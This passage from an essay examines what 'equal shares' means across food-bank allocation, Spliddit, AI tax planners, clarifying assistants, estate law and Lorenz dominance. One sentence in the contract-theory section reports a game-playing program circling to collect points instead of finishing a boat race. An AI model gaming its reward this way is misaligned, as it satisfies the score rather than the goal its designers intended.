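| 10, 20, 30, 10, 20, 30 | 120 | unfair | unfair | fair | fair |

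The last two outcomes cost the same and get opposite verdicts in every column. Readers can see why from the specification, which lists the needs, the worth of each award and the test. An applicant who thinks Carol needs 20 rather than 30 knows which number to dispute.

The notation still doesn't show who estimated the needs, whether Alice applied for herself or for a family of five, or how many awards of each size exist. The outcome in the top row includes six of the largest awards, which the definition of an outcome allows whatever the budget is. An award's worth also can't depend on who receives it, though Mendez and Kampik avoid this limit in an example about jackets by giving each agent a ranking of all the sizes.

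Mendez and Kampik also provide software, Tiles, for building a rule from connected blocks. The equality rule has three blocks, which list the agents, add up what each received, and check that the sums match. For equity, the designer adds a block that looks up needs and replaces the last check with one that compares sums with needs. This makes it easy to see where two rules differ. But they used only toy examples and generally applicable measures, and they leave for later work how readable people find the blocks.

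The measure of inequality matters once perfect equality is out of reach. Mendez and Kampik include Jain's index, which engineers use for computer networks, and one minus the Gini coefficient, which they consider closer to social uses. Jain's index is

J = (Σxᵢ)² ÷ (n × Σxᵢ²)

where xᵢ is what person i receives and n is the number of people. Both measures equal 1 when everyone gets the same. Suppose four people share 40 units in one of two ways.

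| Shares | Jain's index | One minus Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 19 | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| 5, 5, 15, 15 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

A program that maximizes Jain's index picks the second plan, and one that minimizes the Gini picks the first. Jain's index squares the shares, so it reacts more strongly than the Gini to the one large share of 19. Few people who ask for "roughly equal shares" have a view on how strongly a measure should react to a large share.

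### Pounds of food and artificial money

Feeding America is a US nonprofit that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. It replaced its allocation rule in 2005. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the change. Prendergast, an economist, sat on the committee that designed the new rule, so he is partly assessing his own work.

Under the old rule, a food bank's place in the queue depended on how many pounds of food it had received relative to its "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to answer. If it refused, the load still counted as food it had received.

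The queue was meant to provide an equal number of pounds of food for each client, and by that standard it worked almost perfectly. A food bank with a 1 percent higher Goal Factor received 1.01 percent more food.

But equal pounds were not equal value, partly because foods differ and partly because food banks differ in what they already have. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food the banks received and knew little about the rest. Committee members repeatedly mentioned the Idaho food bank, which got offers of potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

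Under the new rule, food banks receive an artificial currency called shares in proportion to their Goal Factor. They use the shares to bid for truckloads in sealed auctions twice each weekday. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. Feeding America did not use real money because food banks in wealthier areas, or with better fund-raisers, could have outbid the rest.

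The auction prices showed how much the old measure had missed. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost more than three times as much as a pound of the median good, while a pound of fresh produce cost only 7.7 percent as much as the median good. One pound of cereal was therefore worth 49 pounds of produce. Suppose two equally needy food banks each received 9,800 pounds of food, one in cereal and the other in produce. Under the old rule, they would have received equal amounts, but at auction prices the produce would have been worth only 200 pounds of cereal.

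These prices measure what food banks still lack, not nutrition or how much people enjoy the food. Prendergast explains that food banks get so much produce from other sources that one more pound is worth almost nothing to them.

Under the new rule, all the food banks receive the same budget in proportion to need, but they buy different things with it. Relative to need, a quarter of them now get less than half as many pounds as before, and another quarter get twice as many, so anyone still counting pounds would conclude that the rule had made things much less fair.

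Prendergast calls food banks "food poor" if they buy less than average of the more expensive foods. These banks received 66 percent more of the cheaper foods and 10 percent more of the expensive ones than under the old system. Both rose because the "food rich" banks left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices. Since nobody had data on what the banks held in stock, he had to use their purchases to infer which ones were short of food. The figures are therefore only indirect evidence that the neediest areas gained.

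The reform changed the currency but kept the baseline. A food bank with generous local donors gets the same budget as an isolated one with the same number of poor clients, so the rule isn't designed to equalize total food per client. It brings those totals closer together only because well-stocked banks tend to spend less, and because Feeding America stops adding shares to a bank's balance once it reaches 200,000.

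Equal budgets per client also didn't give small food banks equal access. A truckload holds 25,000 to 30,000 pounds, and the most popular loads could cost more shares than a small bank had. So the committee let smaller banks borrow shares without interest and let any banks bid jointly. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 percent of winning bids used credit.

The new system still uses pounds in one part. The total number of shares grows with the total weight of food, because the committee thought adjusting for changes in quality would be too complicated.

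### Stakeholders write a rule for donated food

Feeding America's committee consisted of food bank directors, staff and academics. A smaller charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, brought in more of the people its rule would affect. Its volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and caterers to organizations that serve people in need. Employees chose the recipients by hand, and 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations.

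For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 23 participants design an algorithm for these choices. The participants included staff, volunteers, donors and people who worked for recipient organizations. The clients who ate the food took no part, and the organizations' employees spoke for them.

The algorithm uses eight factors: travel time, the number of clients an organization serves, access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood, the neighbourhood's median income, its poverty rate, the weeks since the last donation, the number of donations in the past three months, and the type of food. Lee and colleagues took these from earlier interviews, keeping the factors that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. Interviewees also thought an organization's speed in handing out food was important, but the algorithm doesn't include it. The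 measures of income and poverty come from official statistics for whole neighbourhoods, so the algorithm counts a poor family in a prosperous area as prosperous.

Each participant repeatedly chose which of two imaginary organizations should get a donation, and software worked out how much weight the participant gave each factor. Of the fifteen participants who also wrote their own scoring rules, ten thought the software's version represented their beliefs better, and five preferred their own.

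When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organizations. The algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which the top choice among m organizations earns m − 1 points, the next earns m − 2, and so on down to zero. The participants also decided how much each group's rankings should count. On average, they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent.

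Everyone favoured areas with more poverty and worse access to food, and every group ranked distance among its top three factors. But staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally.

They also disagreed about whether larger or smaller organizations should have priority. Even the staff were split, some favouring mid-sized organizations and others large ones. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Much of this dispute may be about whether the unit is the organization or the client. Treating clients equally means sending more food to organizations that serve more of them, while size can be ignored if the aim is to treat organizations equally.

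The way the researchers asked a question could also change the answer. One staff member favoured income and poverty when she wrote scores for each factor, but travel time when she compared pairs of organizations. She kept the model based on her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations.

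| | Staff decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations per organization | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas, without lengthening drives. But picking eligible organizations at random gave a Gini coefficient of 0.32, so by that measure random selection was fairer than the participants' rule. The participants had also wanted need to count, which a Gini coefficient of donations doesn't measure.

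This Gini also gives every organization the same weight, whatever its size. The participants' own organizations included one that served 20 clients a month and one that served 500. If each received four carloads of 60 meals over the five months, their donations would be equal by this measure, even though the first would have received 12 meals per client and the second about half a meal.

### Why people reject a provably fair division

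Some systems ask users how much they value each thing instead of relying on existing records. Spliddit, a free website from Carnegie Mellon University, does this for rent, chores, goods and credit for joint work. Its methods have mathematical guarantees, for example that a division of rent will be envy-free if everyone enters their true valuations.

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, had 55 people in small groups use the site and rate the results from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 5, but 30 percent rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36 percent rated the group's result that low.

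The most common reason was that people counted something else. About two thirds thought fairness required an even distribution, and many wanted equal amounts of money or equal numbers of tasks even when everyone's preferences had been met. One participant was pleased to have received more than the others but said "it's also not fair".

Suppose Ann and Ben have to cook eight times and dust once between them. Both rate dusting as twice as bad as cooking once. If Ben dusts once and cooks three times while Ann cooks five times, each bears half of the total burden by their own ratings, even though Ben does four tasks and Ann does five.

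Now suppose Ann hates dusting and rates it seven times as bad as cooking. The chores then add up to 15 for her (8 for cooking and 7 for dusting) and still 10 for Ben. To give each the same fraction of their own total, Ben dusts once and cooks twice, and Ann cooks six times. Each then has 40 percent of the burden by their own ratings, but Ann has twice as many tasks as Ben.

The example also shows how sensitive such a rule is to the numbers people enter. If Ann's seven was just an emphatic way of saying "I'd rather not", she has ended up cooking an extra evening because she exaggerated. Lee and Baykal found that participants used different rules of thumb to turn their feelings into numbers, and that extreme entries distorted the division for the whole group. Some people entered false values to get what they wanted, to avoid competition or to help someone else. The site also compared every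 chore with one randomly chosen baseline chore, which could skew the answers of anyone with strong feelings about that chore.

For goods, Spliddit gives each user 1,000 points to spread over the items. If Ann would pay $8 for the chocolate and $2 for the crisps, and Ben would pay 80 cents and 20 cents, both enter 800 and 200, so the site treats them as caring equally. This gives every user the same influence, which some designers would want. But several participants had no strong preferences and would gladly have given way to someone who did, and the site had no way to record this.

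Lee and Baykal then had 103 people divide real chores in a laboratory kitchen, either with Spliddit or by talking. People who talked rated their own share 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who used the site. Talking let each group settle what to count, and some divided the work by time, some by skill and some by who volunteered. It also let people see what others wanted and made them partly responsible for the result, so we can't tell how much of the difference in ratings came from a better choice of currency. The participants were mostly young and had only a few chores to divide, and a city can't settle its budget through this kind of conversation.

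### Two AI systems from the early 2020s

Researchers have also used AI to search for the allocation rule itself. The designer specifies what counts as a good outcome, and a program looks for the rule that scores best.

Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, used a simulated economy whose inhabitants gather materials, trade and build houses to earn coins. Another program learns to set their taxes. It tries to maximize equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and

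equality = 1 − G × N/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of inhabitants and G is the Gini coefficient of their coins. The result is 1 if all inhabitants have the same number of coins and 0 if one inhabitant has them all.

Multiplying this by the total reveals a stricter principle than the two names suggest. If there are four inhabitants and x₁ to x₄ are their coins, from poorest to richest, the score is

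2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0x₄

As long as the inhabitants' order from poorest to richest stays the same, an extra coin for the poorest adds two points and an extra coin for the richest adds nothing. The richest inhabitant's work still raises the program's score, but only because the program can tax the proceeds.

Compared with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent. The later paper *The AI Economist* (2021) reports that the learned policy beat a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on equality times productivity, by more than 12 percent with four inhabitants and by 8.6 percent with ten. When the researchers scored policies by the inhabitants' welfare, which also counts the effort of working, the advantages were over 8 percent with four inhabitants and 2 percent with ten.

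Counting only coins ignores effort, so two inhabitants with 50 coins each count as equal even if one worked twice as long. The simulation has no families, so the designers didn't have to choose between persons and households as the unit. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes the work as a proof of concept and doesn't endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

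Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote on the rule. Four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows before a rule pays it out. If F is the fund after growth, eᵢ is what player i received and cᵢ is what player i contributed, three simple rules are:

- equal amounts: F/4
- in proportion to coins contributed: F × cᵢ/Σcⱼ
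- in proportion to the fraction contributed: F × (cᵢ/eᵢ)/Σ(cⱼ/eⱼ)

Suppose the players put in 8 coins altogether and the fund grows to 12.8.

| Coins received | Coins contributed | Equal amounts | By coins contributed | By fraction contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Like the rules for claims on an estate, these rules each equalize something different: the payout per player, per coin contributed, or per fraction of the starting coins contributed. If every player receives the same payout, the player who contributed nothing ends with 5.2 coins, and the one who contributed everything ends with 3.2.

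The researchers trained a program on simulated players and voters to find a rule that people would vote for. In games with real people, a majority preferred its rule to each of the three simple ones. The learned rule paid players roughly according to the fraction of their starting amount they contributed, so it favoured those who started with little but gave generously, and paid little to those who held back. However, votes are imperfect evidence of what people think is fair, because when one player starts with more than the other three, those three have a majority and can vote for whatever pays them best.

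More recent work has replaced the specially trained planner with a language model. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that such a planner achieved the best social outcome in a simulation of four tax systems, including Saez's formula, by raising equality without much loss of productivity. A more capable planner can get closer to the target it is given, but that doesn't make the target a better account of what people mean by equality.

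### Is the currency whatever was already on record?

These cases suggest that designers tend to equalize a quantity that someone already records. The pattern is clearest in Feeding America's queue, which used pounds because the organization knew the weight of every load but not its value to the recipient. At 412 Food Rescue, data availability was an explicit condition for including a factor. The inhabitants' coins in the AI Economist also fit the pattern, but less well, because the researchers built the simulation and could have recorded anything, and they did later score policies by welfare.

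Feeding America's auctions and Spliddit don't fit the pattern. Both use valuations that nobody had recorded, so both had to create a way to collect them. In Koster and colleagues' game, the computer recorded every coin, but the records could support any of the three payout rules equally well, so choosing among them took votes. Available data can limit which rules a designer considers without determining the choice. The six cases are also a poor sample of how designers usually work, because they are ones that researchers found interesting enough to write about.

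Using the recorded quantity can be reasonable when better information is hard to get. Prendergast thinks offering every food bank the same thing was probably close to the best Feeding America could do with the information it had. Getting better information took more than a year of committee meetings, a new currency and a three-month trial in which food banks practised bidding. That was worth the trouble for an organization that moves 300 million pounds of food a year, but three flatmates sharing a bag of snacks can ask each other what they want.

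## Asking what was meant, and choosing a default

Flatmates need only a few seconds to ask each other what they want. A city that wants to know what its residents mean by "equal shares" has to reach them, explain the alternatives and wait for replies. If it doesn't ask, it needs a default reading to apply when nobody has said which one they mean.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the specifier of the city's $1,200 fund assigns a probability of 0.6 to an equal award per household, which would give household A $600, and 0.4 to an equal award per person, which would give A $240. The table shows how many dollars go to the wrong household under three possible awards.

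| Award to A | Misplaced if residents meant households | Misplaced if residents meant persons | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $0 | $360 | 0.4 × 360 = $144 |
| $456 | $144 | $216 | 0.6 × 144 + 0.4 × 216 = $172.80 |
| $240 | $360 | $0 | 0.6 × 360 = $216 |

The best guess is $600, with an expected loss of $144. If an answer would reveal the right reading for certain, the expected loss would fall to zero, so the specifier should ask whenever asking is less of a burden than misplacing $144.

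The value of a question is the expected loss of the best guess now, minus the expected loss of the best guess after hearing the answer. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that talk with people. The system subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each possible question, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar calculation, based on expected regret, to model when people ask for clarification.

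The value of asking depends on how much the payment differs between readings, as well as on how unsure the specifier is. The flat award per household and the square-root reading both give A $600, so a specifier split evenly between them gains nothing for this payment by asking. A specifier who is 90 percent sure that residents want equal final household incomes ($1,150 for A), and thinks there is a 10 percent chance they want equal final incomes per person ($160), has an expected loss of 0.1 × 990 = $99 if they choose the more likely reading without asking.

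The order of questions can matter too. Suppose the specifier considers four readings equally likely.

| Award to A | Counting households | Counting persons |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | $600 | $240 |
| Equal final incomes | $1,150 | $160 |

Any guess from $240 to $600 minimizes the expected loss, at $337.50. Asking about the unit leaves an expected loss of $275 if the answer is households and $40 if it is persons. The average is $157.50, so the question is worth $180. Asking only about the baseline leaves an expected loss of $180 or $495, depending on the answer. The average is still $337.50, so that question is worth nothing on its own, because a change of baseline moves A's award up when households count and down when persons do. Once the specifier knows that households count, asking about the baseline is worth $275.

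These figures assume that every misplaced dollar is equally bad. A specifier who thinks one large error is worse than several small ones might minimize the squared error instead, and would then give A $456, which matches neither reading. The figures also assume that the list of readings is complete and that the 0.6 is more than a guess. If the correct number is 0.9, asking the question is worth only $36.

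A misplaced dollar isn't lost, since the other household gets it, so someone has to decide what it is worth to prevent the mistake. If the city would pay ten cents per dollar, the $144 justifies spending $14.40, which is enough for a phone call but not a survey. If the same answer would settle twelve monthly payments, the city could spend $172.80.

The calculation also assumes the payment is final. If the city could correct a mistake for $20, acting first would cost 0.4 × 20 = $8 on average, less than the $10 cost of asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this comparison. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each possible question, a language model answers as the user would under different guesses, and the assistant estimates how much better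 it could act after hearing the answer. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question.

In a test on planning household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did around 6 percent better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer, it often found no benefit in asking first. General-purpose reasoning models were worse at choosing whether to ask, and they asked fewer questions as the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort.

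Another language model simulated those users, and none of the tasks was about fairness. A simulated user notices mistakes reliably, but a resident who sees "$600 each" may not realize there is anything to correct. Once household A has spent an extra $360, the city can't easily get it back.

### What to ask

A specifier could ask about the fund in at least three ways. The most direct is to ask in the abstract whether the city should equalize awards or final incomes, and whether it should do so between households or persons. An answer fills the blanks exactly, but only if people understand the terms and can foresee what their answer implies.

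It's easier to choose between concrete allocations, such as $600 each or $240 and $960. But one allocation can fit several readings, as $600 each fits both the flat award and the square-root scale. The specifier should therefore add a case where the readings differ, such as one where household B has a higher income. Survey respondents also tend to favour the first option on a list, so the order should vary from person to person.

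A specifier can also show each allocation in several units.

| | First option: A and B | Second option: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Award per household | $600 and $600 | $240 and $960 |
| Award per person | $600 and $150 | $240 and $240 |
| Household income afterwards | $1,100 and $2,200 | $740 and $2,560 |
| Income per person afterwards | $1,100 and $550 | $740 and $640 |

This lets people see that each option is equal in one respect and unequal in others. It is also a lot to read. In experiments by Evers and colleagues, seeing two units weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it.

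Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared different kinds of questions in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, an early study with GPT-4. The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 made up cases for some participants to judge and asked others yes-or-no or open questions. A comparison group wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. After up to five minutes, GPT-4 predicted each person's answers to new cases.

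Questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every topic, although the study had too few participants to be sure of this for the moral questions. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". People who are asked about fairness in the abstract could easily make the same mistake. They might endorse "the same for every household" and then object to what a family of four receives. This is a good reason to follow an abstract question with a concrete case.

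More recent work trains models to choose which questions to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to stay within the effort that users choose to spend. It builds on a method by Zhang and colleagues, who simulated users with different interpretations of the same request and trained a model to prefer the question whose answers best recovered each interpretation. For the fund, asking "Should a family of four get more than a person living alone?" would show whether a resident means equal awards per household or equal awards per person. Asking "How many people live in each household?" wouldn't help, since residents with either reading would give the same number.

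However, simulated users may be a poor substitute for people on questions of fairness. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated participants well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to check them against real people before relying on them.

### When the question shapes the answer

The wording of even a well-chosen question may determine the answer. Suppose the answer has probability r of matching the reading residents would settle on after careful thought, whichever reading that is. A specifier who follows the answer has an expected loss of $360 × (1 − r). If r is 0.8, the expected loss is $72, so the question is worth $72 instead of $144. If r is 0.6, the question is worth nothing, because the specifier was already 60 percent sure.

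To check whether talking with GPT-4 had changed people's views, Li and colleagues compared how often people answered "yes" to each test case after talking with the model and after writing a paragraph. They found no shift, which is reassuring, but the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. They also didn't compare two wordings of the same question, though experiments on fairness have found that wording can have large effects.

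A more basic difficulty is that residents may have had no particular reading in mind. Asking them then prompts them to choose one rather than revealing what they meant. A choice made with the figures in view is still better than none, but the specifier shouldn't present it as what residents wanted all along.

Asking more people can also reveal a disagreement. Suppose six of ten residents want equal awards per household and four want equal awards per person. The numbers are still 0.6 and 0.4, but they are now the shares of residents who hold each view, so asking more about what they meant will not reduce the $144. The residents have to persuade each other, vote or compromise.

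A vote would again require deciding whether to count persons or households. If only the recipients vote and each supports the reading that pays their household more, counting persons gives household B a four-to-one victory, while counting households produces a tie. The city could instead ask residents who don't stand to gain, or ask everyone before they know which households will receive money.

Some groups may also have agreed on "equal shares" because it was vague. Council members who disagree about whether to divide a fund equally among persons or among households might all vote for the phrase. Asking them to define it could prevent a bad payment, but it could also revive the disagreement and leave the city without the fund.

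### Three equal divisions of an estate

A court can't ask a dead person what they meant, so inheritance law relies heavily on defaults. If a will leaves everything "to my descendants in equal shares", it's unclear whether each person or each branch of the family should get an equal share, and a court has to decide if the relatives can't agree. Similar questions arise when someone dies without a will. A book from 1785 called the rules for such cases "the will which the law makes".

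Suppose a widow leaves $360,000. Her daughter Ann is alive. Her son Ben has died and left one child, and her son Carl has died and left three.

| Method | Ann | Ben's child | Each of Carl's children | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per capita | $72,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 | every heir's share |
| Per stirpes | $120,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | each branch's share |
| Per capita at each generation | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | shares within a generation |

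Per capita means "by the head", so the five heirs get a fifth each. Per stirpes means "by the roots", and each of the widow's three children heads a branch that gets a third. Ben's child takes Ben's third, and Carl's children split Carl's third.

Per capita at each generation also starts with three shares of $120,000, and Ann takes hers. *Explaining the Different Distribution Methods in Estate Plans* describes how the dead children's shares then go into a pool, which the grandchildren who inherit divide equally. Here four grandchildren share $240,000, so each gets $60,000. Carl's branch gets $180,000 in total and Ben's gets $60,000. Ben's child would have received $120,000 if Carl had left one child instead of three.

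These terms don't settle who is included. CNB's *Wealth Preservation* (2026), a bank's guide for clients, warns that a gift to "my children per capita" differs greatly from one to "my issue per capita", where "issue" means descendants. In its example, Ann is the only living child and could claim all $360,000 under the first wording. If she has two children and the second wording includes them, seven heirs would each get about $51,429.

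### What people want done with their estates

*A Battle of Wills* (Hirsch, 2023) compares surveys of people's wishes with the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that US states can adopt. The Code uses per capita at each generation for estates without a will. Its drafters cited a survey in which 71.1 percent of 761 clients preferred this method. Hirsch points out that only 361 were clients of estate lawyers, and 66.2 percent of them preferred it. The other 400 were students, of whom 75.5 percent preferred it. Three earlier surveys found stronger support.

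The evidence therefore favours the Code's method, though people who die without a will are poorer on average than those who can pay an estate lawyer, and may want different things. A third of the clients did not want what the rule provides, so it would disappoint many people even if the survey were representative.

There is strong evidence that parents want equal shares for their living children. Many studies have found that parents usually divide their estates equally, and in one early survey most people wouldn't leave more to a child with special needs, preferring to rely on the other children or the state. But only 38 percent wanted equal shares when one child had looked after them in old age. Hirsch doubts that a default could reflect this, because courts would need evidence of who did the caring, and intestacy rules traditionally depend on facts that are easier to establish.

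People also disagree about who counts as a child. In a survey of 109 stepparents, 57 percent wanted to leave their stepchildren at least as much as a biological or adopted child. The figure was 75 percent among those whose stepchildren had grown up full time in their home, and 37 percent among those whose stepchildren had grown up in the other parent's. These groups were small, but a later survey of 716 stepparents found a similar difference. Under the Code, stepchildren who were not adopted by their stepparent inherit only if the stepparent leaves no surviving spouse or eligible blood relatives.

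An average can be a poor default when people's wishes are far apart. In a survey of 500 unmarried people with partners, respondents with a living parent and no children wanted to leave their partner 43 percent of the estate on average. Their answers clustered around nothing, half and everything, with nothing the most common, so a default of 43 percent would suit very few of them.

### Defaults for most people, and defaults that make people speak

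In law, a majoritarian default is a rule that gives most people what they would have chosen. Its main advantage is that fewer people have to pay to avoid it. Suppose 66 of 100 people want per capita at each generation, the other 34 want per stirpes, and everyone who dislikes the default pays $500 for a will. The wills would cost $17,000 in total under the first default and $33,000 under the second. Hirsch adds that a popular default helps people who can't afford a lawyer, because they get roughly what a lawyer would have written for them.

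Hirsch also describes an error-minimizing default, which matches what people believe the law already is. This is useful when people write their own wills without checking the law, as they did for 19 to 36 percent of wills in the studies he cites. If most people think "in equal shares" means equal shares for every heir, a court that reads it as equal shares for each branch of the family will defeat their plans. Hirsch would use these defaults mainly where surveys can't establish what people want.

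A third approach sets the default to something people don't want, so that they have a reason to say what they want. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called this a penalty default in their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. Under American sales law, a court can supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. Ayres and Gertner explain that the buyer and seller can settle the quantity much more cheaply than a court can, and that the threat of having no contract makes them do it.

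Penalty defaults can also make one party share what it knows. In an English case from 1854, a carrier was late in delivering a broken mill shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court didn't make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. A miller who knows this rule will tell the carrier what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

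The city's fund could work the same way. The national government could provide the $1,200 and require its return unless the council states whether "equal" refers to households or persons. The council knows about this condition and can meet it with one sentence. But if the council forgets, the households lose the money, even though they had no power to add that sentence. A penalty default is fairer when the penalty falls on the party that can clarify the wording.

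It also fails if people don't know the rule or put off dealing with it. Listokin and Morley (2023), in *A Survey of Preferences for Estate Distribution at Death Part 1*, surveyed 9,000 American adults and found that those in a traditional family with children would leave their spouse about 52 percent of the estate, while the Code gives the spouse all of it. In *A Survey of Preferences for Estate Distribution at Death Part 2*, they report that people also want to leave much less to their parents, and much more to siblings, more distant relatives and friends, than the law provides. If these answers reflect what people would put in a will, the law already gives many of them a reason to write one, yet over half of Americans have no estate plan.

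### What contract theory offers designers of AI

An incomplete contract doesn't cover every situation that could arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes for a learning program. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. They argue that gaps like this are largely unavoidable, for many of the same reasons that contracts have gaps.

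Several of those reasons apply to software that divides a fund into "equal shares".

- The designer may not have thought of households of different sizes.
- Writing rules for rare kinds of household may cost more than it seems worth.
- The designer may want to equalize welfare but have no way to measure it.
- The designer may expect to revise the rule later or leave hard cases to an official.

People can also stay silent strategically. Someone in household B who expects the city to count persons might avoid raising the question, in case the council decides to count households instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties to a contract sometimes withhold information like this, though they think the comparison with AI is less direct here.

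Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the same shared background. If a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, nobody expects him to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. The contract doesn't mention hurricanes, but law and custom supply the missing term.

This works best where there is a settled convention. A system asked to divide a restaurant bill among friends can reasonably split it per person. For the $1,200, people in the same city may have no common convention, and for an estate, the law may differ from what people ordinarily want. A system that picks an interpretation anyway is choosing a default. A court that does so usually has to give reasons, and the losing party may be able to appeal. The designer of an AI system would have to provide both the reasons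 and a way to appeal.

### Burdens and hidden choices

Questions take people's time, especially if a specifier asks about currency, unit, baseline and period one after another. A question can also lead people towards the quantity it mentions, though they at least know that someone has asked them to choose.

A default takes no effort from the people it affects, who may never learn that there was an alternative. It can therefore stay in place long after the evidence for it has become dated. The Code's drafters justified giving a spouse the whole estate by citing studies, the newest of which is now almost 50 years old. The people whose wishes this rule is meant to follow are dead by the time it applies, so they can't object that it is out of date. Hirsch could find only three sections of the Code for which the drafters explicitly cited any quantitative studies.

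A specifier can make a default easier to notice by stating it beside the main alternative: "We have counted households, so each gets $600. Counting persons would give A $240 and B $960." This takes little effort and gives people a chance to object before the city pays. But the notice has to reach household B, because A has no reason to object to $600.

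## Allocations acceptable under several readings

Even when the city announces its default, it has picked one reading. It could instead look for an award that people who favor different readings would all accept.

Under the five readings of the $1,200 fund, the best awards for household A are $600, $240, $1,150, $160 and $600. If an award gets worse under each reading as it moves further from that reading's best, then $100 is worse than $160 under all five, and $1,200 is worse than $1,150. The city can therefore reject $100 and $1,200 without deciding what "equal" means. This method is called dominance, and one allocation dominates another if it is at least as good under every admissible reading and better under at least one.

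Sen used the same idea to measure inequality. His intersection approach starts with several defensible rankings and keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked.

Dominance leaves most pairs of awards from the fund unranked. Of any two awards between $160 and $1,150, the lower is closer to $160 and the higher is closer to $1,150, so the readings disagree about which is better. If the city also accepts readings that compare a whole year's money, under which A should get nothing or everything, dominance rules out no award.

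Agreeing on part of the reading helps. Suppose residents want equal final incomes after dividing B's income by an equivalence scale m. A's award is then

(2,800 − 500m) ÷ (1 + m)

which is $1,150 if m is 1 and $160 if m is 4. If residents can't agree on a scale but all think it lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the city can reject anything below $443 or above $820.

### Lorenz curves

Dominance is more useful for choosing between measures of inequality. A Lorenz curve plots the share of the total held by the poorest person, then by the poorest two, and so on up to the whole population. If one distribution's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first distribution Lorenz-dominates the second.

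The table shows three ways to divide 40 units among four people. Jain's index and the Gini coefficient rank the first two in opposite orders.

| Shares | Poorest person | Poorest two | Poorest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 19 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 40 |
| 5, 5, 15, 15 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| 9, 9, 9, 13 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 40 |

The poorest person, and the poorest two together, do better under the first plan than under the second, but the poorest three together do worse. The two plans' curves therefore cross, so measures of inequality can rank them differently. All three groups do better under the third plan than under either of the others, and both measures rank it first.

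According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, all inequality measures that meet four conditions agree whenever one distribution Lorenz dominates another. Each measure must ignore who holds which income. It must stay the same if every income is multiplied by the same number or if the whole population is duplicated. It also must not rise when a richer person transfers income to a poorer one.

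The reason is a result that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1970. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) explains that if two distributions have the same total, a series of transfers from richer to poorer people can turn the one with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve without changing anyone's rank. For example, taking 6 units from the richest person in the first plan and giving 2 to each of the others produces the third. Anyone who thinks such transfers reduce inequality has to prefer the third plan.

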